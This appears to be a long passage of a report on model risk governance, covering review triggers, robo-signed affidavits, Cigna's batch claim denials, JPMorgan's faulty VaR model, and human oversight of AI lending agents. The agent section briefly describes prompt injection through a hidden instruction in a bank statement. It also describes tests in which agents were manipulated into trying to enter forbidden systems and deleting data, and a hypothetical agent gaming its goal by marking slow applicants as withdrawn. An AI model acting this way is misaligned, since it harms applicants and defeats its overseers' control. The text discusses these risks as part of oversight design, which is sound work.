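A trigger is an event, such as a breached performance limit, that starts a review regardless of the review schedule. The main argument for triggers is that faults can appear at any time between scheduled reviews. If in April the credit bureau changes how it defines a missed payment, a review the following March comes far too late. Most of the hospital model's decline happened between 2020 and 2022, so reviews in 2018 and 2019 would probably have found little.

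Triggers also save work. In Risk.net's *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, banks complain that they use scarce staff to validate models of limited importance. The large banks in Deloitte's survey had an average of 365 models each, excluding the largest outliers. A bank with that many models would have to finish one review every day of the year to review them all annually. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) treats the timing as a trade-off between keeping a model's reliability steady and limiting the total cost, with the firm using signs of drift to decide when to intervene.

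But triggers work only for things the lender measures. It can't measure how refused applicants would have repaid, so that can't set off a trigger. Measures based on repayment also arrive late. The 2011 guidance warned that if a bank changed its lending standards and its credit models didn't quickly reflect this, the bank could make costly decisions before the decline in performance became apparent. It also described validation as an important check in good times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic. Most borrowers are repaying then, so a trigger based on missed payments is unlikely to go off.

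People may also have reasons not to trigger a review. In Deloitte's survey, the model's owner or developer usually did the monitoring. If Keller's team finds that version 3.3 has breached a limit during its busiest month, reporting the breach could cause the department to miss its sales target. A review on a fixed date takes place even if nobody admits to a problem.

For a high-risk model, the lender should have both a fixed revalidation date and a trigger for earlier review, as OSFI recommends. Version 3.3 could keep its yearly date but be reviewed earlier if, say, missed payments exceed the prediction by more than 20% for two months in a row. Rao should set that limit before the model goes live, because it is easy to find reasons for a looser limit after a breach.

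Triggers alone are probably enough for the call-centre forecast, because the manager will notice within days if it is wrong. Nearly a third of the institutions that ProSight (2026) surveyed before SR 26-2 came out didn't validate their lowest-risk models on a fixed schedule.

### When the date passes

The strictest rule would have the scoring software reject version 3.3 from 13 March 2027 unless Hale had renewed its approval, so nobody could ignore the date. But the lender would then have to decide applications another way, and it may have too few loan officers to do so. It could go back to version 3.1, but that might be worse.

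A firm can enforce a revalidation date only if it has planned for operating without the model, because an approver with no fallback will almost always extend the date. OSFI wants contingency plans for models that fail or become unavailable. Yet many banks don't document failure plans even for their most important models, according to Risk.net's *Model Risk* series, which draws on a 2026 study of 44 banks.

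Some extensions are reasonable, for instance if Rao is ill or the lender expects much better data in a few weeks. The PRA wants exceptions, such as using a model without the required approval or validation, to be temporary and supported by senior management. The lender could let Hale grant one extension of up to 60 days, with a written reason and an added safeguard, such as having a loan officer review every refusal with an estimate between 7% and 9%. The board's risk committee would have to agree to any further extension.

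Surveys show how often banks validate models, but published figures on overdue reviews are hard to find. Banks in Deloitte's survey reported validating 39% of their models annually, 35% every two or three years, and the remaining 27% every five years, only once, or never. In ProSight's survey, more than three-quarters of institutions reviewed their highest-risk models every year, and 68% said these reviews sometimes led to a new validation. Only 40% said they would pause a model if a problem was severe enough, so few seem likely to stop one just because its revalidation date has passed.

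Backlogs seem to be common. ProSight's respondents, at banks of all sizes, said they had fewer staff than they needed. An older Risk.net article, *Model validators squeezed by stress test deadlines*, reported that banks couldn't validate their stress-testing models properly because the regulatory deadlines for the tests were so tight.

A modest shortage of staff can do a lot of damage if the firm handles it badly. Suppose the lender has 60 models due for yearly review, but Rao's team can review only 50 a year. If the team takes them in strict rotation, each model is reviewed every 14.4 months. About ten are overdue at any time, none by more than two and a half months. If each review catches 80% of faults, the average time a fault goes unnoticed rises from 9 months to 10.8.

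If the team does the easiest reviews first, it can keep 50 simple models on schedule and never reach the ten hardest. The lender again has ten overdue models, but now they are probably its riskiest, and some of their faults may never be found. If Hale extends all ten dates, the inventory will list no overdue models. The board should therefore see each model's risk rating and the date of its last full review, not just a count of missed dates.

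## When a signature does not show who was responsible

A model's record can show every approval signed and every review done on schedule, and still mislead people about who examined the model. The signer may never have looked at it, or may have seen a problem and signed anyway. Mortgage companies, a health insurer and a bank have all had to answer for approvals like these. Only the bank was approving a risk model, but the other cases show what can happen when a firm needs thousands of signatures a month.

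### Affidavits that nobody had checked

In many American states, a lender needs a court's permission to foreclose on the home of a borrower who has stopped paying. Judges usually rely on an affidavit, a sworn written statement in which an employee of the lender or its agent confirms what the borrower owes, and decide the case without hearing a witness.

At GMAC Mortgage, which handled foreclosures for lenders, Jeffrey Stephan signed many of these affidavits. He described the process under oath in the *Oral Deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), taken for a foreclosure case in Maine. Outside lawyers supplied the figures, and his team of 14 printed the documents, filled in the blanks and stamped names on them. Stephan had received three days' training and had no role in foreclosures beyond signing. In the Maine affidavit, he stated that he had custody and control of the mortgage's records.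 When the borrower's lawyer showed him his signature from ten months earlier, he did not remember signing.

ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal* reports that Stephan signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, and possibly 10,000. Neither he nor his team verified the information in them. The ABA Journal calculated that signing 10,000 a month left him a minute and a half for each, which assumes he worked about 250 hours. In an ordinary 168-hour month, he would have had one minute. An employee of another bank, Chase, testified that she had no personal knowledge of what she signed, but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

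In September 2010 GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states, and the way its affidavits had been signed became known as robo-signing. National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer* quotes the company's defence that it had made a procedural error and believed the affidavits were factually accurate.

The Federal Reserve and three other agencies then examined about 2,800 foreclosure files at 14 mortgage companies, and their findings support part of this defence. Borrowers in the sample were seriously behind on their payments, and the companies generally had the right to foreclose. But the examiners found many inaccurate affidavits, and a small number of foreclosures that should have stopped because the borrower had filed for bankruptcy, had legal protection as a member of the armed forces or had agreed new terms. Someone reading the files might have noticed these exceptions.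 The sample was too small to estimate how many foreclosures across the country were wrong.

The agencies took formal action against all 14 companies and made each one hire an independent firm to review its foreclosures from 2009 and 2010. Even so, Reuters reported in July 2011 that at least six people already known for signing documents without reading them had recently signed thousands more.

The failure in this case was false attestation. An affidavit has value because somebody swears to have checked its contents, but nobody had checked this one. The false attestation would have been a failure even if every figure had been right.

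### A doctor's name on a software decision

The American health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to handle claims for certain cheap tests and treatments. The software lists the diagnoses that justify each one. If a patient's doctor bills for a vitamin D test and gives a listed diagnosis, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise, the claim goes to one of Cigna's medical directors, doctors employed to review claims.

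In 2023 ProPublica reported, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees, that these doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at that rate.

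One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor had ordered a $350 blood test. It confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay because the test wasn't "medically necessary", and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because there was no record of an earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled them seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial.

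The system also made it worthwhile to deny small claims. Reviewing a claim individually could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay the claim. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, and estimated that this would produce 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million. At about $135 saved per denial, individual reviews would probably have cost more than they saved.

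Cigna replied that the press coverage was full of errors. It said that PxDx applies to only about 50 low-cost procedures, that 94% of the claims it reviews are paid automatically, and that patients have already received the treatment. It added that doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected diagnosis code and that medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. Cigna also said that the system only matches codes and doesn't use algorithms or artificial intelligence. In its court filing, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm.

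Most of this reply doesn't address how carefully the doctors reviewed the remaining 6%. If 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims, the software would have handled about five million claims in two months, so both sides' figures could be right. Whether code-matching counts as an algorithm also matters little, because the software has made the decision if the doctor adds nothing to the result.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, and Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on that request in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). For this ruling, the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true. Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary. The judge found that this promise couldn't reasonably mean that an algorithm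 may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and therefore let the patients pursue their claim that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members.

The patients lost other parts of the case. The judge dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of them also lost their claims about PxDx, because Cigna presented evidence that it hadn't used the system on their bills and they offered no evidence to the contrary.

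No court has yet decided how the doctors reviewed the claims. By August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed a March 2027 deadline for arguments on whether the suit can proceed as a class action, and the court's earlier schedule set the trial for November 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

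Cigna's denial letters carried a doctor's name, so patients would assume that a doctor had used medical judgement, but if the allegations are right, no doctor had done so.

### A model approved with a known weakness

In 2012 JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, made the trades. Two 2013 reports describe how the bank approved a new risk model for these trades. One is by JPMorgan's management task force, and the other, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, is by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

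The office measured its risk by value at risk (VaR), here an estimate of the loss it should exceed on only one trading day in twenty. In January 2012 the office's trades pushed the bank over its bank-wide VaR limit of $125 million. The bank raised the limit until the end of the month, while the office hurried to get approval for a new model that it expected to produce lower figures. The bank's Model Review Group approved the model on 30 January. The office's VaR then fell from $132 million to $66 million, according to the Senate report.

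The reviewers knew that staff had to copy and paste data between the model's spreadsheets. They noted that this process was prone to error, and approved the model with a plan for the office to automate it. Nobody checked whether the office had done so. The task force found some evidence that pressure from the office had made the reviewers work faster and perhaps overlook operational flaws. The model's developer had never built a VaR model before and hadn't received the support he asked for.

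One spreadsheet was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet calculated 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%, instead of 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%. This made the market look about half as volatile as it was. The task force couldn't determine how much of the fall in VaR came from this error.

The bank went back to the old model on 10 May 2012 and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. In September 2013 it agreed to pay about $920 million to American and British regulators over the losses and its handling of them. The faulty model didn't cause the losses by itself. The Senate report counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012, and managers who ignored those warnings might well have ignored a correct VaR too.

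Unlike the foreclosure affidavits, this approval followed a real review, but nobody enforced a condition attached to it. The lender would repeat that failure if it did not enforce Martin Hale's condition about applicants with short credit histories.

### Why people sign without checking

A firm can often predict that people will sign without checking by comparing the number of items with the hours available. If Cigna's doctors had spent even five minutes on each of the 300,000 denials, they would have needed 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for two months. Most of the 14 mortgage companies likewise had too few staff, and examiners criticised them for putting speed before accuracy. A manager who assigns one person 10,000 affidavits a month is choosing to have them signed without proper checks.

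The JPMorgan reviewers had only one model to assess, so incentives and deadlines are more likely causes of the approval than volume. The traders wanted a lower risk figure, and the temporary limit was about to expire. At Cigna, careful review would have used up much of the saving. The company says its doctors had no incentive to deny claims, and ProPublica didn't report one. But the doctors received monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases they had cleared, and that count gave them no credit for taking the time to read a file.

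Signers may also lack a realistic way to refuse. Stephan's whole role in foreclosures was to sign, so refusing would have meant not doing his job. JPMorgan's reviewers could reject a model, but rejecting this one would have left the office over its limit. Conditional approval is tempting in this position because the launch goes ahead and the reviewers can still say they raised the problem.

Automation bias is a less convincing explanation for these three cases. People prepared Stephan's documents, and the Cigna doctors reportedly saw no patient records that could have contradicted the software. The bias matters more for the lender's loan officers, who can see both the model's estimate and the applicant's file.

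Even conscientious people can stop checking carefully, because checking a model that is usually right is rarely rewarding. Suppose the model gives bad advice in one application out of 100, and a proper check takes five minutes. A loan officer who never misses an error will still spend more than eight hours on checks for each error they find. Their manager will notice the eight hours, but may never hear about the bad loan or unfair refusal that the checks prevented.

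### Experiments on people checking AI

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues tested whether training protects people from automation bias. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a version of ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases.

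Doctors who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received correct advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, which combines the harm done by bad advice with the loss of good advice. The doctors were also working on written cases, with no patient to examine. Still, their training didn't enable them to catch all the errors.

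In a much larger experiment the same year, *Bias in the Loop*, Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 participants check an AI's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants who had to correct each error they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than people who liked it.

The extra work of correcting an error may be enough to discourage people from reporting it. If Anita Rao has to fill in a long form for every problem she finds but can approve a model with one click, the lender is giving her an incentive to overlook problems. It would be better if approval and refusal took about the same effort, for example by requiring written reasons for both.

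A reviewer can also make good output worse. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 cases right. A loan officer who corrects four of its ten errors but wrongly overrules it in five of the other 90 cases lowers the total to 89. The lender would learn this only by recording both the corrections and the mistaken overrides.

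### When it is fair to blame a signer

These experiments make it harder to blame a person just because an error got past them. It seems fair to blame a signer for a fault only if they knew about it or could have found it with reasonable care, and were also able to act on it, for instance by refusing to sign, restricting the model's use or taking the problem to someone more senior.

These conditions resemble those in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, a 1980 article by the political theorist Dennis Thompson. He held officials responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it and didn't act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is a poor excuse if the official should have found out.

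A signer can deserve blame for signing even when they aren't to blame for the error. Stephan may have had no way to discover that a particular borrower had filed for bankruptcy, but he knew he hadn't checked the figures and swore to them anyway.

#### A junior reviewer with one hour

Suppose Rao is away and her manager gives Leo Brandt, a new analyst, one hour to review a model before its release. In 2% of the applications, the developer has entered a monthly income as an annual one. Brandt needs three minutes to compare an application with the applicant's payslips, so he can check 20. His chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If he had 15 hours, he could check 300 applications, and his chance would be 99.8%.

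If Brandt works carefully and finds nothing, he isn't to blame for missing the error, but he would be to blame for signing a statement that he had tested the data thoroughly. He should write that he checked 20 applications in one hour, and that this isn't enough to support an approval. That takes less courage than refusing to sign, though a new employee may still fear the consequences. Most of the blame belongs to whoever set the one-hour limit knowing that it left no time for thorough testing.

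The firm may blame Brandt because his name is on the review. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails, which protects the system and its designers. Li and colleagues warn that this can happen to anyone who signs without adequate evidence, time and powers.

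The foreclosure scandal only partly fits Elish's description. Stephan became the public face of robo-signing, but the federal agencies took action against the companies and made them change their processes. Blame doesn't have to stay with the person who signed if investigators ask who designed the work.

#### An approver misled by the developer

Suppose Pavel Novak runs twelve tests on a model, deletes the one it failed and gives Rao a file with the other eleven. Rao's tests happen not to cover the same problem. Hale reads her report, asks sensible questions and approves the model. Novak is to blame for the fault, and Hale isn't, because reasonable care on Hale's part wouldn't have revealed it.

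A small change to the facts would alter this judgement. If the file's introduction mentioned twelve tests and the results listed eleven, Rao should have asked about the missing one. If she reported the gap and Hale signed without waiting for an explanation, he would share the blame, because an approver is still responsible when he avoids questions whose answers might delay the launch. TSB's chief information officer was in a similar position when he vouched for a supplier whose tests he knew were unfinished.

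Even when Hale is blameless, he has to answer for the approval. He should explain what he relied on, withdraw the model if necessary and make sure the lender reconsiders the people it wrongly refused.

#### A committee in which nobody's vote was decisive

Suppose a committee of five unanimously approves a bad model when only three votes were needed. If any one member had voted no, the model would still have passed four to one. Each member can truthfully claim that their own vote made no difference, although together they put the model into use.

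When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He preferred to judge each person by their own contribution. He thought it was inadequate to blame the person at the top, who may have had little to do with the decision, or the whole organisation, because that ignores large differences in what people did.

The committee's votes alone don't show which members were responsible. A member who received Rao's report and didn't read it failed in a duty that was theirs alone. So did a chair who allowed five minutes for an item that needed an hour. A member who asked for a postponement and recorded a dissent has a good defence, unless they knew of a danger so serious that they should have taken it to the board. A larger committee doesn't reduce each member's blame. If all five members neglect the report, each is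 fully to blame for their own neglect.

#### A model whose behaviour nobody could predict

In the cases so far, somebody could have found the fault. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in his 2004 article *The Responsibility Gap* that this won't always be true of machines that learn. If a machine keeps changing its own behaviour after release, its makers and users may be unable to predict what it will do. They then lack the control that would make it fair to blame them, and perhaps nobody deserves blame for the harm. Matthias thought society had to accept this gap or stop using such machines, and he considered stopping unrealistic.

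Version 3.2 doesn't create this gap, because it stays the same until Novak changes it and Rao can test it before release. A credit model that updated itself every night would come closer to creating it, because perhaps nobody could have foreseen that the model would refuse a particular applicant in September.

But people who can't predict a model's behavior can still know that it is unpredictable. If Hale allowed the nightly updates without limiting how far the model could move, he knowingly exposed people to a risk they had no say in. It would be fair to blame him for that decision, even if he couldn't have foreseen the refusal. This reply narrows Matthias's gap but doesn't close it. Even if Hale set careful limits and had the updates monitored, the model could still harm an applicant in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. The lender should then compensate the applicant without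 pretending that somebody was at fault.

### What an empty signature can still establish

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a 2022 article by the legal scholar Ben Green, examined 41 such policies and found that they mostly expected people to perform checks that the evidence suggests they can't do well. Green argued that these policies can also make things worse, because a human in the process reassures the public about a flawed algorithm and gives its makers somebody else to blame. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before relying on it.

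For example, Cigna's plans promise that a medical director decides, which reassures only people who don't know how little time the decision takes. Meeting Green's demand for evidence would have exposed the problem early, because testing whether doctors can spot wrong denials in 1.2 seconds would take an afternoon.

One reply to the critics is that a firm can assign accountability by role before anything goes wrong. It then knows who must explain a failure and fix it, even if it hasn't settled who deserves blame. This avoids much of the problem of many hands, because even if five people share the blame for a model, one of them has to answer for it. British regulators rely on the same idea when they require banks to name a senior manager responsible for model risk.

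But assigning a role doesn't make the arrangement fair. If Hale is accountable for every model but can't hire reviewers or delay a launch, the lender has only chosen in advance who will take the blame. His powers have to match what he is accountable for. A simple test is whether he has ever delayed a launch and kept his job and bonus.

A signature given without review is also evidence that the process failed. Stephan's name on thousands of affidavits helped lawyers see that he couldn't have checked them, and Cigna's counts of cases per doctor let reporters see the same about its doctors. Investigators can also use such a signature to find the person who knows how the firm really produced the document. If the mortgage companies had submitted unsigned printouts, borrowers would have had nobody to question under oath.

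This evidence usually comes out late. Stephan had led the signing team since about 2008, and Cigna had used PxDx for more than a decade before the 2023 reports. Both firms had the numbers throughout, so a lender should review its own rather than wait for a lawsuit.

### Measuring whether anyone reviewed the model

A firm can check whether a review was real by recording what reviewers do as well as what they sign. No single measure is reliable, because staff can satisfy most measures without thinking.

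| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time between opening the evidence and signing | Hale approves a 40-page report after two minutes | He may have read a printed copy, or left the file open during lunch |
| Share of models that reviewers refuse, restrict or send back | None in several years | Developers may be very good, or may fix faults before the formal review |
| Detection of planted errors | Reviewers miss mistakes that a careful check would reveal | Reviewers who suspect a test look harder than usual |
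| Fresh review of a random sample | A second reviewer often reaches a different answer | Both may share the same blind spot |
| Conditions completed on time | Models stay in use after a deadline passes | The owner may tick a condition off without meeting it |

Review time is the easiest measure to collect. It works best as a minimum, because a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim can't have read the file, but spending ten minutes doesn't guarantee a good decision. The lender could work out the shortest plausible time for each kind of review and investigate any that took less. It should also look for approvals that cluster just before a deadline, as JPMorgan's did.

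Refusal rates are hard to interpret without an estimate of how many models a good reviewer would refuse. Suppose one model in ten arrives with a serious fault, and a good reviewer catches 80% of these. That reviewer should send back about 8% of models. The chance of sending back none out of 40 would be 0.92⁴⁰, or less than 4%, so a reviewer with that record should be able to explain it. Setting a target for refusals would be a mistake, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting models for trivial reasons.

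Appeals are a poor substitute for a random sample. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 100 claims out of 1,000. If 5% of patients appeal, whether or not the denial was wrong, appeals will reveal only five of the 100 errors. Patients with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal, but many will pay a small bill to avoid the trouble. According to ProPublica, the US congressional committee that wrote to Cigna in 2023 noted that about 80% of appeals succeeded in another part of the company's business. That figure doesn't show how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. A doctor's review of 200 randomly chosen denials, using the full patient files, would be much better evidence.

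Planted errors are the most direct test of whether reviewers check what they sign, particularly when they review many small cases. An insurer could add 100 claims that clearly deserve payment to the batches waiting for denial. Doctors who approve whole batches with one click would catch none of them. The insurer has to keep a list of the planted claims and remove them before any letters go out.

Small tests give uncertain results. A reviewer who finds seven out of ten planted errors might have a true detection rate from about 35% to 93%. With 28 out of 40, the range narrows to about 53% to 83%. Rao reviews too few models for the lender to collect that many results quickly, so the lender could plant several errors in one practice file or combine results from the whole team.

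The lender should use these results to fix the review process before it disciplines anyone. If Rao misses errors in a one-hour review but catches them when she has two days, she needs more time. If she misses the same kind of error however long she has, she may need training or a colleague with different expertise. If she finds the errors but Hale approves the models anyway, the board should ask him why.

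## Sign-off for generative models and AI agents

Version 3.3 only produces an estimate, and it gives the same applicant the same estimate every time. A generative model, which writes text or code in response to instructions, is less predictable. An AI agent is usually a generative model with access to software tools, so it can plan a task and carry it out in many steps, such as opening files, sending emails or moving money.

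Suppose Joan Keller wants to buy an agent to take over the loan officers' cases, which come from applicants with less than a year of credit history. The agent would read each applicant's payslips and bank statements, ask for missing documents, and approve or refuse the loan. A supplier would run the underlying language model on its own computers.

### Why the usual review fits agents badly

Anita Rao would first have to deal with the agent giving different answers to the same application. If it approves an applicant 90% of the time and refuses otherwise, a single test run will probably miss the refusal. Ten runs would give her a 65% chance of seeing at least one refusal (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and twenty runs would give her an 88% chance. She would need to repeat this for every test case.

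A reviewer may have no correct answer to compare with the output, for instance when an agent writes to an applicant to explain a refusal. The Financial Stability Board suggests using subject-matter experts as evaluators in such cases. It also wants firms to consider whether an agent's actions were appropriate, not only whether it reached its goal. For example, an agent could correctly refuse an applicant after opening medical letters it did not need.

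Martin Hale would have trouble defining what he was approving. The FSB warns that small changes to the wording of a prompt, the instructions given to a language model, can significantly change the model's output. If Keller's staff changed "check that income is regular" to "check that income is secure", the agent might start refusing people on temporary contracts, although the model's version number would be the same. New tools matter even more, because an agent that can only recommend loans can make a bad recommendation, but one connected to the payment system can also send out the money. Hale's signature should therefore cover the prompt, tools, permissions and settings, as well as the supplier's model version.

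The supplier may not tell him when that version changes, and Rao can't inspect the model as she inspects Pavel Novak's. In its *Response to Consultation*, the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a trade association for financial firms, gives early results from its 2026 survey. More than half of the firms couldn't validate outside models as thoroughly as their own. Most had limited access to the model's design and training data, knew little about updates, and couldn't test its performance independently.

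Speed is the other difficulty. If the agent handles 200 applications a day and takes 50 steps on each, it takes 10,000 steps a day. At 30 seconds per step, approving them all would take 83 hours, so the lender would need about ten people working on approvals full-time. The FSB gives the example of an agent that takes hundreds of steps towards a goal and can make an error in any of them.

Outsiders can also influence an agent through the material it reads. A loan applicant could submit a bank statement with a hidden instruction to approve the loan, an attack known as prompt injection. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes tests at a large life insurer in which people manipulated agents into trying to enter systems the agents weren't allowed to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

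The Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several participants said their traditional approach to validation wouldn't be sustainable as generative models and agents spread, because it depends on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs (Bank of England, 2026). They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems can do. These firms would benefit from lighter validation, but their technical point is sound. Rao could learn more about Keller's agent by trying to make it misbehave than by studying the model's billions of parameters.

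### What American guidance leaves out

SR 26-2, the American bank guidance, excludes generative AI and AI agents. In a footnote, the Federal Reserve explains that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still expects banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to guide their choice of controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover.

If the invented lender is a large American bank, the guidance therefore applies to version 3.3 but not to the agent that would decide the cases version 3.3 can't handle. Banks now have the least guidance on the systems that are hardest to validate, although it is fair to wait because detailed guidance on agents could go out of date quickly. A cautious bank could still apply the same principles to agents, starting with independent review and a clear statement of purpose.

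The American agencies also promised a request for information, a formal invitation to comment that often comes before new guidance or rules. As of December 2026, there is no clear sign that they have issued it.

### The Financial Stability Board's six forms of oversight

The FSB published the final version of its voluntary recommended practices on AI on 15 October 2026. The June consultation draft describes six common forms of human oversight, and press accounts of the final report don't mention any change to them. The table gives an example of each form applied to Keller's agent.

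| Form of oversight | What people do | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | A loan officer confirms each approval and refusal |
| AI-in-the-loop | Stay in control while AI helps them monitor | Software alerts an officer when the agent's refusals rise sharply |
| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | An officer takes over when the agent has low confidence |
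| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy the AI has and set its limits | Hale signs a list of what the agent may and may not do |
| Kill switch | Stop or restrict the AI | Rao can return all cases to the loan officers |
| Contestability | Hear appeals against the AI's outputs | A refused applicant can ask a person to reconsider |

A firm should probably combine these forms, because several of them are weak alone. A kill switch is no use until somebody notices a problem. Appeals help only the people who make them, and the insurer Cigna expected few patients to appeal.

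The FSB gives approving a health insurance claim as an example of a decision that might suit human-in-the-loop oversight. The reports about Cigna's doctors suggest that a person's approval isn't enough by itself. The FSB regards oversight as meaningful only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and it wants firms to investigate reviewers who always agree with an agent. It also recommends that the staff who monitor a system after release should not have helped design it.

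### Approving an agent's limits

For highly autonomous systems, the FSB points to human-in-command oversight because people can't follow every decision in real time as a firm uses more agents. They can still decide in advance which actions to forbid and which need approval. For agents that handle money, the June draft suggests human approval or dual authorisation above a set value, restricted access to payment systems, and a record of every transaction.

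Hale might sign limits like these for the first six months:

- The agent may request documents and approve loans of up to 5,000.
- It may recommend a refusal, but a loan officer must decide.
- It must pass the case to a loan officer if two documents disagree about income.
- It may not release money or change a customer's bank details.
- It must stop after 100 approvals in a day until an officer restarts it.

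The lender has to enforce these limits with software outside the agent. If they exist only in the prompt, the agent may misread them, or a hidden instruction in a bank statement may override them. Software that blocks payments stops the agent from sending money in either case.

*Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, an article in the trade publication The Asian Banker, describes an FSB case study of a large bank that monitors more than 80 million signals a day for signs of fraud. An agent proposes new detection rules, and the bank's fraud team approves each one before it takes effect. The system has helped to write or update three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and contributed to a fall of more than 20% in fraud losses, though these figures don't show how much the approval step added.

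The Asian Banker presents this as the most hands-on form of oversight because a person approves every rule, though nobody approves each payment that a rule blocks. The fraud team's role is much like Hale's when he approves a scoring model, and the team can approve every rule because there are far fewer rules than payments.

Limits, however, cover only what somebody thought of. If Keller tells the agent to reduce the number of incomplete applications, it could mark slow applicants as withdrawn without breaking any of Hale's five limits. An employee would probably realise that Keller didn't want to remove customers who were still interested. The FSB seems to have taken this kind of risk more seriously in its final report. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, the FSB dropped its earlier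 advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees" and now warns that they "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways".

The final report also calls for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and for more intensive oversight of riskier uses. Approving the limits is therefore meant to reduce individual approvals, but some will remain.

### What the industry wanted changed

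Financial firms objected to the word "human". The IIF asked the FSB to rename the practice "human accountability and effective oversight", because firms might otherwise assign people to low-value checks. It argued that AI may prove better than people at watching for rare events over long, uneventful periods. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) also opposed wording that could require human oversight in every case. It preferred automated controls, alerts and comparisons with other models for low-risk and internal uses.

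Both groups represent firms that would save money on reviewers, but the argument about attention fits the evidence on how people check systems that are usually right. The argument is strongest for low-risk work, such as an agent that sorts internal emails. Neither group wanted to remove people's responsibility for the results.

GFMA also suggested that business departments could test and monitor some low-risk uses without the independent risk team. The IIF went further in one respect, arguing that separate development and governance teams aren't essential for every use. This could be reasonable for the email sorter, as long as someone outside Keller's department agrees it is low-risk.

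The FSB doesn't appear to have accepted the new name. The tenth of the twelve final practices in DIGIT's list is still "human oversight", in proportion to the risks, complexity and autonomy of each use.

### Officials' doubts and the case for individual approval

Some officials had already questioned human-in-the-loop review. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May 2026 that Bank of England and FSB executives thought it more important to retain overall accountability. Another version of the article names the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body for securities regulators, instead of the FSB. In that version, regulators warn that assigning a person to check individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They want firms to make somebody responsible for the integrity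 of the whole process, as firms would have done before generative AI.

Making a manager answer for the whole process would make it harder for the lender to blame a loan officer who had no time to check the AI agent's decisions. The manager would have to explain the staffing, the testing and the choice of agent.

European banking supervisors focus more on the people doing the checking. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reported, also in May, that the European Banking Authority had been meeting national authorities to make sure bankers adequately oversee work that AI increasingly handles. The authority's concerns included repetitive middle- and back-office tasks, which banks are keen to automate.

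There is a good case for keeping individual approval for serious decisions, because checking a sample can reveal a pattern of errors without helping most of the people affected. Suppose the agent refuses 300 loan applicants a week and 15 of those refusals are wrong. If Rao checks 40 refusals at random, she has almost a 90% chance of finding at least one mistake. On average, however, she would find only two, leaving 13 applicants wrongly refused. Some errors are also impossible to reverse. Compensating a loan applicant is easier than undoing a wrongful arrest or a harmful medical treatment.

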